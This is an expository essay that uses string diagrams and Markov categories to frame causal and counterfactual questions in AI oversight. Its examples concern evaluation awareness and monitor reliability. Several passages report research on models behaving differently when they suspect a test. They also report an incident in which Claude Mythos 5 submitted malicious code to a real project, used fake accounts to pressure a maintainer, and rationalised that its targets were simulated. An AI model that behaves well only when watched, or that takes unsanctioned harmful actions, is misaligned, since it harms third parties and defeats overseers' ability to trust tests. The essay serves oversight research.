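# String diagrams, Markov categories and the counterfactual questions of AI oversight

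## The causal questions an AI overseer asks

A string diagram is a drawing of a process in which wires stand for variables and boxes for the mechanisms that connect them, so a reader can follow a wire to see what feeds into what. Researchers in quantum theory and computer science have used such drawings for about twenty years. More recent work applies them to chance, using Markov categories, which are collections of random processes that can be run in sequence or side by side, with fixed rules for copying and discarding values. In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull (2023) used these categories to express in diagrams the theory of cause and effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed over four decades. Scientists in fields from health to economics use that theory to ask whether a treatment cured a patient or a policy worked.

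People who test, monitor and investigate AI systems ask oversight queries, which are questions about a system's behaviour or internals whose answers would bear on whether to trust the system, correct it or stop it. Some are questions about counts, such as how many alarms a monitor raised last week. Others contain an "if". One that has become pressing is whether a model that behaved well in a test would still have done so if it had not thought it was being tested.

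Safety testing assumes that a model's behaviour in tests is a guide to its behaviour in use. This assumption can fail when a model infers that it is being evaluated and adjusts its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on being evaluated so often that the results seemed unreliable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no unprompted sabotage of research in one round of tests but listed increasing evaluation awareness among its reservations.

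The institute faced the same problem again after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later put several models in a simulation of that situation. They had no transcript of a newer model, Opus 5.5, carrying out the attack. But they suspect this improvement is partly because Opus 5.5 is more aware that someone may be evaluating its alignment, which generally leads models to hold back.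 If they are right, we can't tell from its good record how Opus 5.5 would act if it didn't suspect an evaluation.

### Seeing, doing and what would have happened

Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie sort causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining, a scheme that *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) summarises. The question about the test can be read as any of these, and the answers can differ. To distinguish the three readings, let T=1 when the model takes its situation for a test and T=0 when it does not, and let Y=1 when the model misbehaves and Y=0 when it behaves well.

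Seeing means reading frequencies off what happened. Of the runs in which the model took the scenario for a test, in what share did it misbehave? In symbols this is P(Y=1 | T=1), the probability of misbehaviour given that T=1. An overseer with logs, and with some way of reading T from them, can estimate it without touching the model. It is tempting to compare the figure with P(Y=1 | T=0) and stop there. The trouble is that runs in which the model suspected nothing may differ from the rest in other ways too. The prompts that Heidari and colleagues used are a case in point. Their evaluation prompts came from benchmarks and their ordinary prompts from logged conversations, so the two sets also differed in topic, style and length. (They built their measuring instrument from 16 matched pairs of prompts, which limits the damage.)

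Doing means changing something in the system. An overseer might ask how often the model would misbehave if it were made to take every scenario for real use, whatever the scenario looked like. Pearl writes this as P(Y=1 | do(T=0)). Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, illustrate the difference between observing and doing with a barometer: an observer can learn about the weather from a falling needle, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment on AI. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Then they adjusted its internal activations, the numbers a network passes from layer to layer, and it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

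Observing a model and intervening on it can lead to very different conclusions. Heidari and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations of six open-weight models that would distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. They found one in every model. At the best layer, it ranked an evaluation prompt as more test-like than an ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 3 for how much awareness of an evaluation it showed. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, and a prompt's position along the direction hardly predicted its response's score (the rank correlation stayed below 0.19). An overseer who only observed the models would conclude that the direction had little to do with what they say. But when the researchers pushed the activations of four models towards the test-like end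 of the direction during writing, the average score rose in three of them, by between about 0.2 and 1.5 points at the most responsive layer. The fourth gave erratic results and many empty responses.

Imagining concerns a single case that has already happened. Suppose the model took the scenario for a test (T=1) and behaved well (Y=0). The overseer asks whether it would have misbehaved in that same run if it had not taken the scenario for a test. If Y₀ is the value Y would have had with T set to 0, the query is P(Y₀=1 | T=1, Y=0), where the part after the bar records what actually happened. Strictly speaking, only a query of this kind is a counterfactual. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of query by their direction in time, with queries about doing typically looking forward to the results of a possible action and counterfactuals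 looking back at alternatives to something that has occurred.

Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give an example, in an introduction to causal models for AI safety, where reasoning back from what was observed changes the answer. A sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. If someone switches the sprinkler off on a random day, the grass may still turn green, because it may rain. But suppose we see that the sprinkler is on today and the grass is green. The sprinkler never runs in the rain, so today must be dry, and the grass would not have turned green without the sprinkler.

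The wording of the test question ("would it have done so") makes it a counterfactual, though many people who ask it probably want a forecast. The forecast, P(Y=1 | do(T=0)), is often enough for deciding whether to release a model, but investigating an incident or judging whether a particular clean run deserves any credit requires the counterfactual.

It is easy to mistake an interventional result for a counterfactual about a particular run. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They produced a summary of its work so far, as is routine for AI agents on long tasks, and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, it still attacked in every sample. Each replay draws fresh randomness,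 so the result is a frequency over possible continuations. It answers an interventional question from a very specific starting point, though it can look like a finding about the original run because each replay starts from that run's real history.

### From a causal graph to a structural causal model

Each kind of query needs a more detailed model than the one before, and one example is enough to define them all. In it, an overseer runs an AI agent through many scenarios and records four yes-or-no variables. The example and its numbers are invented.

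| Variable | What the value 1 means | Probability of the value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| K | The scenario looks artificial | 0.5 |
| T | The model takes the scenario for a test | 0.8 if K=1; 0.2 if K=0 |
| Y | The model misbehaves | 0.15 if T=1 and K=1; 0.05 if T=1 and K=0; 0.60 if T=0 and K=1; 0.20 if T=0 and K=0 |
| M | A monitor flags the run | 0.90 if Y=1; 0.05 if Y=0 |

The explanation for the numbers is that the model holds back when it suspects a test, and that artificial-looking scenarios contain stronger temptations because their writers were trying to provoke misbehaviour. K therefore raises misbehaviour directly and lowers it by making the model suspicious.

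A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. In the example, the arrows run from K to T, K to Y, T to Y and Y to M. The missing arrows are also assumptions. By leaving out an arrow from T to M, we assume that the monitor catches misbehaviour equally well whether or not the model suspects a test, which a real overseer would have to check.

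A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph together with one channel per variable. A channel is a box that gives a probability distribution over outputs for every input: the channel for T, for instance, takes the value of K and returns a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 that T=1. The table lists all four channels, so the example is a complete causal Bayesian network. Multiplying the channels gives the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values:

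P(K, T, Y, M) = P(K) × P(T | K) × P(Y | K, T) × P(M | Y)

An ordinary Bayesian network has the same ingredients, but as Han and colleagues note, its arrows need not have any causal meaning as long as they get the statistical independences right. Such a network is enough to make predictions from observations. Predicting the effect of an intervention also requires knowing which channel the intervention replaces, and the joint distribution does not contain this information. In the garden example of Hammond and colleagues, the joint probability of sprinkler and grass can be written as a sprinkler factor times a grass-given-sprinkler factor, or equally as a grass factor times a sprinkler-given-grass factor. One needs the graph to know which factor changes when somebody turns on the tap.

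With AI systems, the direction of an arrow can be in real doubt. The example has an arrow from T to Y because it assumes that the model forms a view of its situation and then acts on it. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of something closer to the reverse in Mythos 5. The model often stated on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. For example, it often inferred that the software project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The investigators take this as support for a "motivated reasoning" hypothesis, in which the reasoning wrongly concludes that the chosen approach to the task is acceptable. If the plan shapes the stated belief, then changing the belief need not change the plan. The replays fit that pattern. After an average of about four additions to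 the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it attacked as often as before. An overseer who drew the arrow from T to Y by default would have expected fewer attacks.

A structural causal model (SCM) splits each channel into a function and a source of randomness. Every variable becomes a function of its direct causes and of its own background variable. These background variables are called exogenous noise because their causes lie outside the model. They carry all of the model's randomness, so their values determine every other variable. Lorenz and Tull call an SCM a functional causal model and treat it as a special case of a causal model, in which every variable of interest has a deterministic mechanism and every noise variable feeds exactly one variable of interest.

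For T in the example, let the noise be the roll of a fair ten-sided die. The model takes the scenario for a test on any roll from 1 to 8 if the scenario looks artificial, but only on a 1 or a 2 if it looks natural. This rule gives the table's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In a language model, part of the noise is the random numbers used to pick each next word from the model's predicted probabilities. The rest represents whatever the overseer did not record, such as the exact wording of the scenario.

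Suppose instead that the model takes a natural-looking scenario for a test on a roll of 9 or 10, and that the rule for artificial-looking scenarios stays the same. The table and all predictions about doing are unchanged. But take a run with an artificial-looking scenario and a roll of 1. If the scenario had looked natural, the model would still have suspected a test under the original rule, but not under the altered one. Lorenz and Tull point out that one can always split a channel into a function and noise, and that the split is far from unique, so a great many SCMs give rise to the same causal Bayesian network. In their view, this is essentially what separates questions about doing from counterfactuals. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* cites a general result of the same kind, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, for the claim that the ladder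 from seeing to doing to imagining is strict.

### What it takes to specify a query

A formalism specifies a query if it gives the query one meaning, shows what one must know to answer it, and shows when it has no answer or no single answer.

In ordinary English, the question about the test is ambiguous because "takes it for a test" covers several states. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instructs its grader to distinguish between inferring that a question comes from or resembles an exam or benchmark and inferring that the user may be testing the AI. A model can draw either inference without the other. *Value Leakage* (2026) rates awareness from 1 to 7 and counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", so getting a yes-or-no T from that scale requires a cut-off. In the Mythos 5 case, the statement that the people in a scenario are simulated often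 accompanied attacks, whereas suspicion of an alignment evaluation tends to go with restraint. A single T covering both would mix influences that may well have opposite signs.

What a model states may not be what drives it, either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to write type hints (notes in the code on a variable's data type) more often in evaluation-like settings than in deployment-like ones. They then resampled the models' written reasoning until no detected mention of evaluation was left. A 7.0% gap between the two settings remained in their main model, and a 65.3% gap in a smaller one. A researcher who edits the transcript changes only whether the model says it is being tested, which is a different intervention from changing whether it believes so.

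No formalism can determine the right T for the overseer. But a reply in the discussion beneath Hammond and colleagues' introduction offers a usable standard, which is that people must agree on how to measure a variable and how to set it. T currently falls well short of that standard, because the probe and the judge in Heidari and colleagues' experiments measure it differently and barely agree.

Suppose the overseer has fixed T anyway. It is still unclear what else would have been different had T been 0. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such sentences by looking for the closest possible world in which the "if" part is true. That could be a world where the scenario looked natural, or one where it looked just as artificial and the model failed to notice. Pearl instead sets up the hypothetical case by explicitly modifying a causal mechanism, as *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026)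 explains. A do-intervention on T sets T to 0 and leaves every other mechanism as it was, so an artificial-looking scenario stays artificial-looking. This gives the question one meaning, but it may not be the one the overseer had in mind. An overseer who wants to know about natural-looking scenarios should intervene on K and let T follow. Real deployment presumably changes both K and T.

Once the mechanisms and the intervention are fixed, only the noise, meaning the values of the exogenous variables, is uncertain. *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (2023) notes that every counterfactual statement of Pearl's form is true or false given all of those values. The probability of such a statement reflects the overseer's remaining uncertainty about them after seeing the evidence.

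The definitions above determine what we need to know to answer each query. For seeing, the joint distribution of the recorded variables is enough. For doing, the table and the graph in the invented example are enough to calculate P(Y=1 | do(T=0)). For the counterfactual about a single run, we also need the functions, the distribution of the noise, and what happened in that run.

If a model recognises every artificial-looking scenario as a test, the probability that it misbehaves in the artificial-looking scenarios it fails to recognise is undefined, because there are no such scenarios. Lorenz and Tull's diagram calculus then returns zero instead of a distribution, where zero means "undefined". The corresponding question about doing can still have an answer if the channel for Y includes an entry for T=0 and K=1, but that entry cannot be estimated from the observed frequencies. This is one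 of their reasons for defining a causal model by its mechanisms and not by its joint distribution.

Other queries have more than one possible answer. Causal theorists call a query identifiable if its answer is the same in every model that fits the graph and data. The two dice fit the same table but give different answers about a single run, so a query about that run may have no single answer until the overseer specifies more about the noise.

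Specifying a causal query and computing its answer are separate problems. Han and colleagues assume a fully specified SCM and ask how long the calculation takes. This depends on how entangled the graph is, and even a well-specified query can take far too long to compute. It can also be easy to get a number when the query is still vague. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to their 16 edits, Mythos 5 went on attacking in three of 25 samples. That is a good estimate of how often the model attacks from that point in the transcript when its summary contains those words, but not of how often it would attack if it believed them.

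## String diagrams and Markov categories

The invented test example has two parts, a graph of four variables and a table of channels, and anyone who works with it has to keep them consistent. Lorenz and Tull want a single mathematical object that holds both. A string diagram, which is both a picture and a kind of formula, does this. Engineers and statisticians have long drawn circuits and Bayesian networks, but Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) write in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* that such drawings usually lack a theory of how to take them apart and put them back together, like the one programmers have for code. String diagrams have such a theory because people build them from small parts by fixed rules.

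### Wires, boxes and the rules for joining them

In the test example, every wire carries a 0 or a 1. A box turns the values on its input wires into values on its output wires, possibly at random. We read diagrams from bottom to top, as Lorenz and Tull do.

Boxes can be joined in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, the output wire of one box becomes the input wire of the next, provided both carry the same kind of value. In parallel, two boxes sit side by side and neither affects the other. A plain wire is a process that does nothing, and wires may cross. A box with no inputs is a state, a box with no outputs is an effect, and a box with neither is a scalar, which in the probabilistic case is a number.

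The meaning of a string diagram depends only on how its parts are connected. If two boxes are side by side, either can slide along its wire, because it makes no difference which runs first. In Piedeleu and Zanasi's construction, each act of joining two parts puts a frame around the result, and diagrams that differ only in their frames count as the same diagram. They compare this to multiplication, where (ab)c equals a(bc), so people write abc. Mathematicians call a collection of wires and boxes that obeys these rules a symmetric monoidal category.

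String diagrams for probability need two more kinds of box. A copy box, drawn as a dot where one wire splits into two, lets a variable's value reach several boxes when the variable has several effects. A discard box ends the wire of a variable that nobody records. *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (Fritz, 2019) defines a Markov category as a symmetric monoidal category in which every wire has a copy box and a discard box that obey the following rules.

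| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Copying again | To get three copies, one may copy either of the first two; the result is the same |
| Swapping copies | Crossing the two copies of a wire changes nothing |
| Copying, then discarding | Copying a wire and discarding one copy is the same as leaving the wire alone |
| Pairs of wires | Copying or discarding two wires together is the same as doing it to each separately |
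| Discarding an output | Running a box and discarding everything it produces is the same as discarding its inputs |

Only the rule on discarding an output restricts the ordinary boxes. Under this rule, if nobody looks at the monitor's flag M in the test example, we can erase the monitor's box from the diagram without changing the probabilities of K, T and Y.

Fritz chose the name "Markov category" because the boxes behave like Markov kernels, another term for channels. The idea is older than the name. Fritz traces it to work by Peter Golubtsov, who used slightly different axioms, and finds it implicit in *Causal Theories*, Fong's (2013) thesis on Bayesian networks. Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs (2019) stated the axioms explicitly under the name "affine CD-categories", where CD stands for copy and discard.

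### Channels as matrices

The main example is FinStoch, the Markov category of finite sets and stochastic matrices. Each wire carries values from a finite set. Each box is a matrix with one column per input value and one row per output value, whose entries are probabilities and whose columns each add up to one. To join a box f from X to Y with a box g from Y to Z, one sums over the values on the wire between them:

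(g after f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) × f(y | x)

This is the rule for multiplying matrices. The boxes for misbehaviour and for the monitor in the test example illustrate it. The misbehaviour matrix has one column for each of the four combinations of K and T.

```
Misbehaviour   K=1,T=1   K=0,T=1   K=1,T=0   K=0,T=0
  Y=1           0.15      0.05      0.60      0.20
  Y=0           0.85      0.95      0.40      0.80

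Monitor        Y=1    Y=0
  M=1          0.90   0.05
  M=0          0.10   0.95

Monitor after misbehaviour
               K=1,T=1   K=0,T=1   K=1,T=0   K=0,T=0
  M=1           0.1775    0.0925    0.5600    0.2200
  M=0           0.8225    0.9075    0.4400    0.7800
```

The top left entry of the product, 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.1775, is the chance that the monitor flags a run in which the scenario looks artificial and the model takes it for a test. The two terms are the chances of a correct alarm and a false alarm.

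Placing boxes in parallel multiplies their probabilities, so each box's randomness is independent of the others'. The copy box sends a value x to the pair (x, x) with probability one. The discard box is a single row of ones. Multiplying a matrix on the left by this row adds up each of its columns, so in FinStoch the rule on discarding an output holds exactly when the probabilities in every column total one.

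The same axioms hold for other kinds of randomness. In the Markov category Gauss, wires carry lists of real numbers, and each box multiplies its input by a matrix and adds normally distributed noise. Joining two such boxes gives another box of the same kind, whose noise combines the noise of both.

### Copying a result and running a box twice

If you flip a fair coin and copy the result, the two copies always agree, so the outcomes are two heads or two tails, with probability ½ each. If you flip the coin twice instead, each of the four combinations has probability ¼. In a diagram, the first case is one coin box followed by a dot, and the second is two coin boxes side by side.

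A box is deterministic if copying its output is the same as copying its input and running the box on each copy. Suppose a box in FinStoch outputs y with probability p for some input. Copying the output gives the pair (y, y) with probability p, while running the box on each copy of the input gives it with probability p². These are equal only if p is 0 or 1, so the deterministic boxes in FinStoch are the ordinary functions.

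Ordinary algebraic notation does not show this difference. Piedeleu and Zanasi point out that the expression f(g(x), g(x), y) could mean computing g(x) once and copying it, or copying x and computing g twice. For a function, the two differ only in how much computation they take, but for a random process their results differ too.

This is why a Markov category has a rule for moving the discard box past other boxes but no such rule for the copy box. Fritz explains that if every box were deterministic, the separate distributions of two variables would determine their joint distribution. The variables could not be correlated, and a theory of probability would have little to describe.

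The distinction matters when an overseer decides how to measure something. In the test example, T's wire splits at a dot. One branch goes to the overseer's log and the other to the box for misbehaviour, so both receive the same value. The chance that the log shows suspicion and the model misbehaves is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.065. If the overseer can't read T during the run, and instead runs the model again on the same scenario to see whether it suspects a test, the diagram needs a second copy of the box for T, with fresh randomness. The model misbehaves in 24% of artificial-looking scenarios and 17% of natural-looking ones, so the chance becomes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.113. The overseer would overestimate how often the model misbehaves while suspecting a test.

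### Processes that can fail

A Markov category has no useful box for an observation such as "T turned out to be 1". That box would be an effect, with an input and no output, and the rule on discarding makes every effect equal to the discard box. If we drop that rule and keep the others, we have a cd-category. (Some authors use the older name gs-monoidal category, from Fabio Gadducci's work on rewriting terms in computer science.)

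Lorenz and Tull work mainly in the cd-category of matrices with non-negative entries, whose columns need not sum to 1. The observation T=1 is the effect that gives 1 when T=1 and 0 when T=0. Attaching this effect to the T wire of the joint distribution of T and Y in the test example leaves 0.065 for misbehaviour and 0.435 for good behaviour on the Y wire. These add up to 0.5, the probability of the observation. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the conditional distribution of Y given T=1.

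Some boxes are defined only for certain inputs. Lorenz and Tull call a box a partial channel if it sends each input to either a probability distribution or zero, which means "undefined". They need the zero for conditioning on events with probability zero. The mechanisms of a causal model are still proper channels, and the channels in any cd-category form a Markov category. One can therefore define a model in the Markov category and do the calculations in the larger cd-category.

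### Wiring as syntax, probabilities as semantics

So far, the boxes in a diagram don't need to contain numbers. Fong used this to separate a causal graph from its probabilities. Given a graph, he takes one wire for each variable. The parts are a copy box and a discard box for each wire, plus one box per variable that has the variable's direct causes as inputs. These boxes are only labels. All the diagrams one can build from these parts form a category, which Fong calls the causal theory of the graph. The category is free, meaning that two diagrams are equal only if the general rules make them so.

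A causal model assigns a set of values to each wire and a channel to each box. This assignment extends to every diagram, because channels can be joined in the same way as the labelled boxes. A map that preserves joining in sequence and in parallel is called a functor. As in a programming language, the wiring is the syntax and the functor gives its semantics. In the test example, the syntax has four labelled boxes, and the functor supplies nine probabilities: one for K, two for T, four for Y and two for M. An arbitrary joint distribution of four yes-or-no variables would need fifteen.

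One syntax can have several semantics. Fong also interprets causal theories in sets and functions, where the causes of each variable fix its value, and in sets and relations, where they only limit which values are possible. An overseer might use the relational interpretation to ask whether a monitor can ever miss a certain action, without estimating how often it does.

Fong distinguishes his models, which are functors, from Bayesian networks. A joint distribution and a graph form a Bayesian network if the distribution can be split into channels along the graph, whereas a functor specifies one particular split. Lorenz and Tull emphasize the functor less. They prove that choosing a causal graph and which of its variables to show is equivalent to drawing a type of string diagram they call a network diagram.

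To draw a string diagram, they start with one box per variable. They split each box's output wire into one branch for each variable that the box's variable directly affects, and connect each branch to the affected variable's box. If the variable is to appear as an output, they add a branch that runs to the top of the page.

The diagram for the test example starts at the bottom with a box for K, which has no inputs. Its wire splits into three branches, which run to the box for T, the box for Y and the top of the diagram. The wire from the box for T splits in two, with one branch entering the box for Y as its second input and the other running to the top. The wire from the box for Y also splits in two, with one branch going to the monitor's box and the other to the top. The monitor's output runs to the top without splitting.

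The whole drawing has four outputs and no inputs, so it is a state. With the nine probabilities filled in, it is the joint distribution of K, T, Y and M. If the overseer cannot read T, we remove the branch of T that runs to the top. T still affects Y through the other branch, and we sum over T's two values.

### Reading independence off a diagram

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once we know Z, learning X gives us no further information about Y. In symbols, P(x, y, z) = P(x | z) × P(y | z) × P(z). Causal theorists use a test called d-separation to find such independences in a graph. The standard version checks whether Z blocks every path between X and Y. A path is blocked if it has a variable from Z in the middle of a chain (A → Z → B) or a fork (A ← Z → B). It is also blocked if it contains a collider, a variable where two arrows meet (A → C ← B), and neither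 C nor anything downstream of C belongs to Z.

Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, test for separation by cutting wires instead of tracing paths, an idea they credit to the physicist Rob Spekkens. The test first discards every output other than X, Y and Z, and erases any box whose outputs are all discarded. It then cuts out the wires of Z, including all their branches. If X and Y end up in separate pieces, Z separates them. Fritz and Klingler prove that this test agrees with the standard one whenever the diagram comes from a causal graph. The erasing step relies on earlier work by Fritz and Wendong Liang (2022) on free Markov categories, whose diagrams contain no boxes with only discarded outputs. Such boxes can be erased in any order until none remain.

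The collider is the hardest case to remember in the standard test, and cutting wires in a string diagram makes it easier. In an example from Fong, whether a person likes a food and whether the food is healthy both affect whether the person eats it. Liking and healthiness are independent, since the person likes 60% of foods, 40% are healthy, and 24% are both. If we discard the choice to eat, its box disappears and the other two variables are disconnected. If we know the choice, its box has to stay, and cutting the wire above it leaves liking and healthiness joined as inputs to the same box. The two are no longer independent among the foods this person eats, where three in seven of those they like are unhealthy but all of those they dislike are healthy.

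To see why cutting works, suppose every remaining wire belongs to X, Y or Z, and the cut separates X from Y. Then no box can touch both an X wire and a Y wire, because that box would still connect them. So each box belongs to one side, and the two sides are connected only through Z. Fritz and Klingler add the boxes one at a time and regroup the diagram at each step until it has the form that defines conditional independence. The regrouping requires the Markov category to have conditionals, which roughly means that one can always generate several outputs in sequence, each with access to the earlier ones.

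In the test example, cutting Y's wire disconnects the monitor's box from K and T, so M is independent of K and T given Y. An overseer can check this against logs. Among the runs in which the model misbehaved, the monitor should flag the same share whether or not the model believed the scenario was a test. If it flags a smaller share when the model believed this, the graph is missing an arrow.

Fritz and Klingler also prove a converse. If every variable is observed and no box appears twice, then any distribution with all the independences implied by the cuts fits the diagram. For the test example, the only condition is that M is independent of K and T given Y. Reversing the arrow between T and Y gives a graph with the same single condition. The overseer therefore cannot tell from logs that pass the check whether suspicion changes what the model does or whether the model's plan changes what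 it claims to suspect, which was the doubt about Mythos 5.

The same proof works for every Markov category with conditionals. These include FinStoch, Gauss and the category of standard Borel spaces, which covers continuous variables as well as mixtures of continuous and discrete ones. They also include finite sets with ordinary functions, and finite sets with relations that record only which outcomes are possible. Conditionals may not exist for general measurable spaces. A distribution with the right independences still fits the diagram there, but the proof that cuts imply independence no longer works.

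Two of the restrictions on the converse matter for AI systems. First, overseers often cannot observe some variables, such as T. The independences that follow from cuts still hold among the observed variables, but they may not be enough to show that the data fit the diagram. Second, a language model uses the same network to produce each piece of text, so a diagram of a long run would contain the same box many times. Independence can't show that two boxes are identical. Two coins with different biases are independent of each other, but a single coin box used twice could not produce both biases. Fritz and Klingler leave open whether their theorem can be extended to repeated boxes.

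## Conditioning and Bayesian inversion

The boxes in the test example run from causes to effects, but an overseer usually has to reason in the opposite direction. For example, when the monitor flags a run, the overseer wants to know whether the model misbehaved in it. Conditioning is the way to answer this kind of question, and also the way to bring evidence about an actual run into a counterfactual.

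A conditional is a channel that, together with a marginal distribution, rebuilds a given joint distribution. If P(x, y) is the joint distribution of X and Y, a conditional of Y given X is a channel c that satisfies

P(x, y) = P(x) × c(y | x)

for all values x and y. On the right-hand side of the diagram, a box for the marginal of X sends out one wire, which splits at a dot. One branch runs to the top and the other passes through c. Probability theorists also call this way of splitting a joint distribution disintegration.

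In the test example, c(Y=1 | T=1) is 0.065/0.5 = 0.13, and c(Y=1 | T=0) is 0.14/0.5 = 0.28. These probabilities average over K, which is more often 1 when T is 1. They are not a mechanism of the model, because the mechanism for Y takes K as an input as well as T.

### Turning the monitor around

Bayesian inversion is a special case of conditioning. Suppose we have a channel f from Y to M and a prior distribution over Y. Drawing y from the prior, copying it and sending one copy through f gives a joint distribution of Y and M. The conditional of Y given M is the Bayesian inversion of f for that prior. Papers on string diagrams often write it f† and call it a dagger.

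For the monitor, the prior is the overall rate of misbehaviour, P(Y=1) = 0.205. Multiplying it by the monitor's channel gives the joint distribution:

| | Y=1 | Y=0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M=1 | 0.205 × 0.90 = 0.1845 | 0.795 × 0.05 = 0.0398 | 0.224 |
| M=0 | 0.205 × 0.10 = 0.0205 | 0.795 × 0.95 = 0.7553 | 0.776 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the inversion. The probability that the model misbehaved is 0.1845/0.224 = 0.823 if there is a flag and 0.026 if there is not.

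The inversion depends on the prior as well as on the monitor, so an overseer can't judge how seriously to take a flag from the monitor's error rates alone. If the model misbehaved in only 1% of runs, the same monitor would still catch 90% of misbehaviour and raise false alarms in 5% of good runs. But the probability of misbehaviour given a flag would be 0.009/0.0585 = 0.154, so more than five in six flags would be false alarms.

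### Conditioning on something that has never happened

Suppose the monitor has a third reading, a severe alert, with probability zero in the overseer's model. For this reading, the defining equation becomes 0 = 0 · c, which every value of c satisfies. Conditionals are unique only up to events of probability zero, so two overseers with the same joint distribution can have conditionals that agree on flags but disagree completely on severe alerts.

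This does no harm as long as severe alerts never occur. But people condition on past data in order to use the result on new data. If the alert goes off after release, the overseer looks up the conditional and finds a number that nothing in the data supports. It may be a software default. (A log of a thousand runs without a severe alert doesn't show that one is impossible, either. The zero may just be a poor estimate.)

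There are two ways to deal with this. The first is to keep the conditional a channel, as a Markov category requires. The probabilities for a severe alert must then add up to one, but any probabilities that do so are allowed. The second is to let the conditional be a partial channel that returns zero for a severe alert. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) prefer the second approach in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, and call the arbitrary probabilities in the first "junk information".

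Lorenz and Tull build this partial conditional from two devices. The first is a cap, an effect with two input wires that gives 1 if their values are equal and 0 otherwise. A comparator passes on the shared value of two equal inputs and gives zero for unequal ones, so discarding its output gives a cap. Di Lavore, Román and colleagues (2025) prove in *Order in Partial Markov Categories* that a cd-category has comparators exactly when it has caps.

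The second device is a normalisation box, a shaded or dashed region of the diagram. For each input, it rescales the contents to total probability one, unless their total is zero, in which case it stays zero. Lorenz and Tull prove that their axioms allow at most one such operation in any cd-category, so the overseer has no choice about how to rescale.

To condition the joint distribution of Y and M on M, we use a cap to bend M's output wire down into an input, then draw a normalisation box around everything. If the input is M=1, the cap removes all cases where M is not 1. The probabilities 0.1845 and 0.0398 remain, and the box rescales them to 0.823 and 0.177. If the input is a severe alert, nothing remains and the box returns zero.

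The partial conditional is useful in practice because its gaps show up in later calculations. Suppose that 2% of the monitor's readings after release are severe alerts. When the overseer feeds the new readings into the partial conditional, the probabilities for Y add up to 0.98, and the missing 0.02 is the share of cases that the old model doesn't cover. With the arbitrary conditional, the probabilities add up to one, so the total doesn't warn the overseer about those cases.

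Di Lavore and colleagues assume that conditionals exist instead of building them from caps and rescaling. They define a partial Markov category as a cd-category in which every box has a conditional that behaves like a partial channel. They consider Lorenz and Tull's construction elegant but mostly suited to discrete probability. Their own definition also covers partial functions, relations and many continuous variables, but it doesn't give a method for finding the conditional.

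### Rules for normalisation boxes

Normalisation is awkward in a larger diagram because the scaling factor depends on everything inside the box, so we generally can't normalise two connected parts separately and then join them. Jacobs and colleagues collect rules for when boxes can be changed safely.

- If two diagrams sit side by side without touching, each can have its own box.
- A channel at the top of a box can move out through the top. Its probabilities add up to one for every input, so it doesn't affect the total.
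- A copy dot or a discard on an input wire can move out through the bottom, because the box rescales each input value separately.
- A box around something already normalised can go.

Nested boxes can also merge into one, which Jacobs and colleagues illustrate with two people who want to meet but can't communicate. Alice picks a place by imagining where Bob would go, and Bob does the same with Alice. Suppose both start by favouring the station with probability 0.6 and the park with 0.4. If Alice conditions on choosing the same place as Bob, she squares these numbers and rescales, which gives the station 0.69. If Bob then conditions on choosing the same place as that Alice, he gets 0.77. Alice's rescaling multiplies both of Bob's numbers by the same factor, which his own rescaling cancels, so he can skip hers and just cube the original numbers and rescale once. With more rounds of reasoning,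 both settle on the station.

The paper's new rule removes a box entirely. Suppose a box contains only a state and a copy dot, with one branch leaving through the top and the other bent down and compared with an input. The output is the input value, weighted by its probability under the state. If that probability is positive, rescaling makes the weight 1. So if the state has full support, meaning that every value has positive probability, the box is equivalent to a plain wire.

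We can apply this rule to the test example, where the monitor has flagged a run and the overseer wants to know how likely it is that the scenario looked artificial. Summing over T leaves a channel from K to Y, with the misbehaviour rates found earlier (0.24 for K=1 and 0.17 for K=0). The derivation starts with a normalisation box containing the state for K, a copy dot, this channel and the monitor. One branch of K leaves through the top, and M's wire bends down to become the input.

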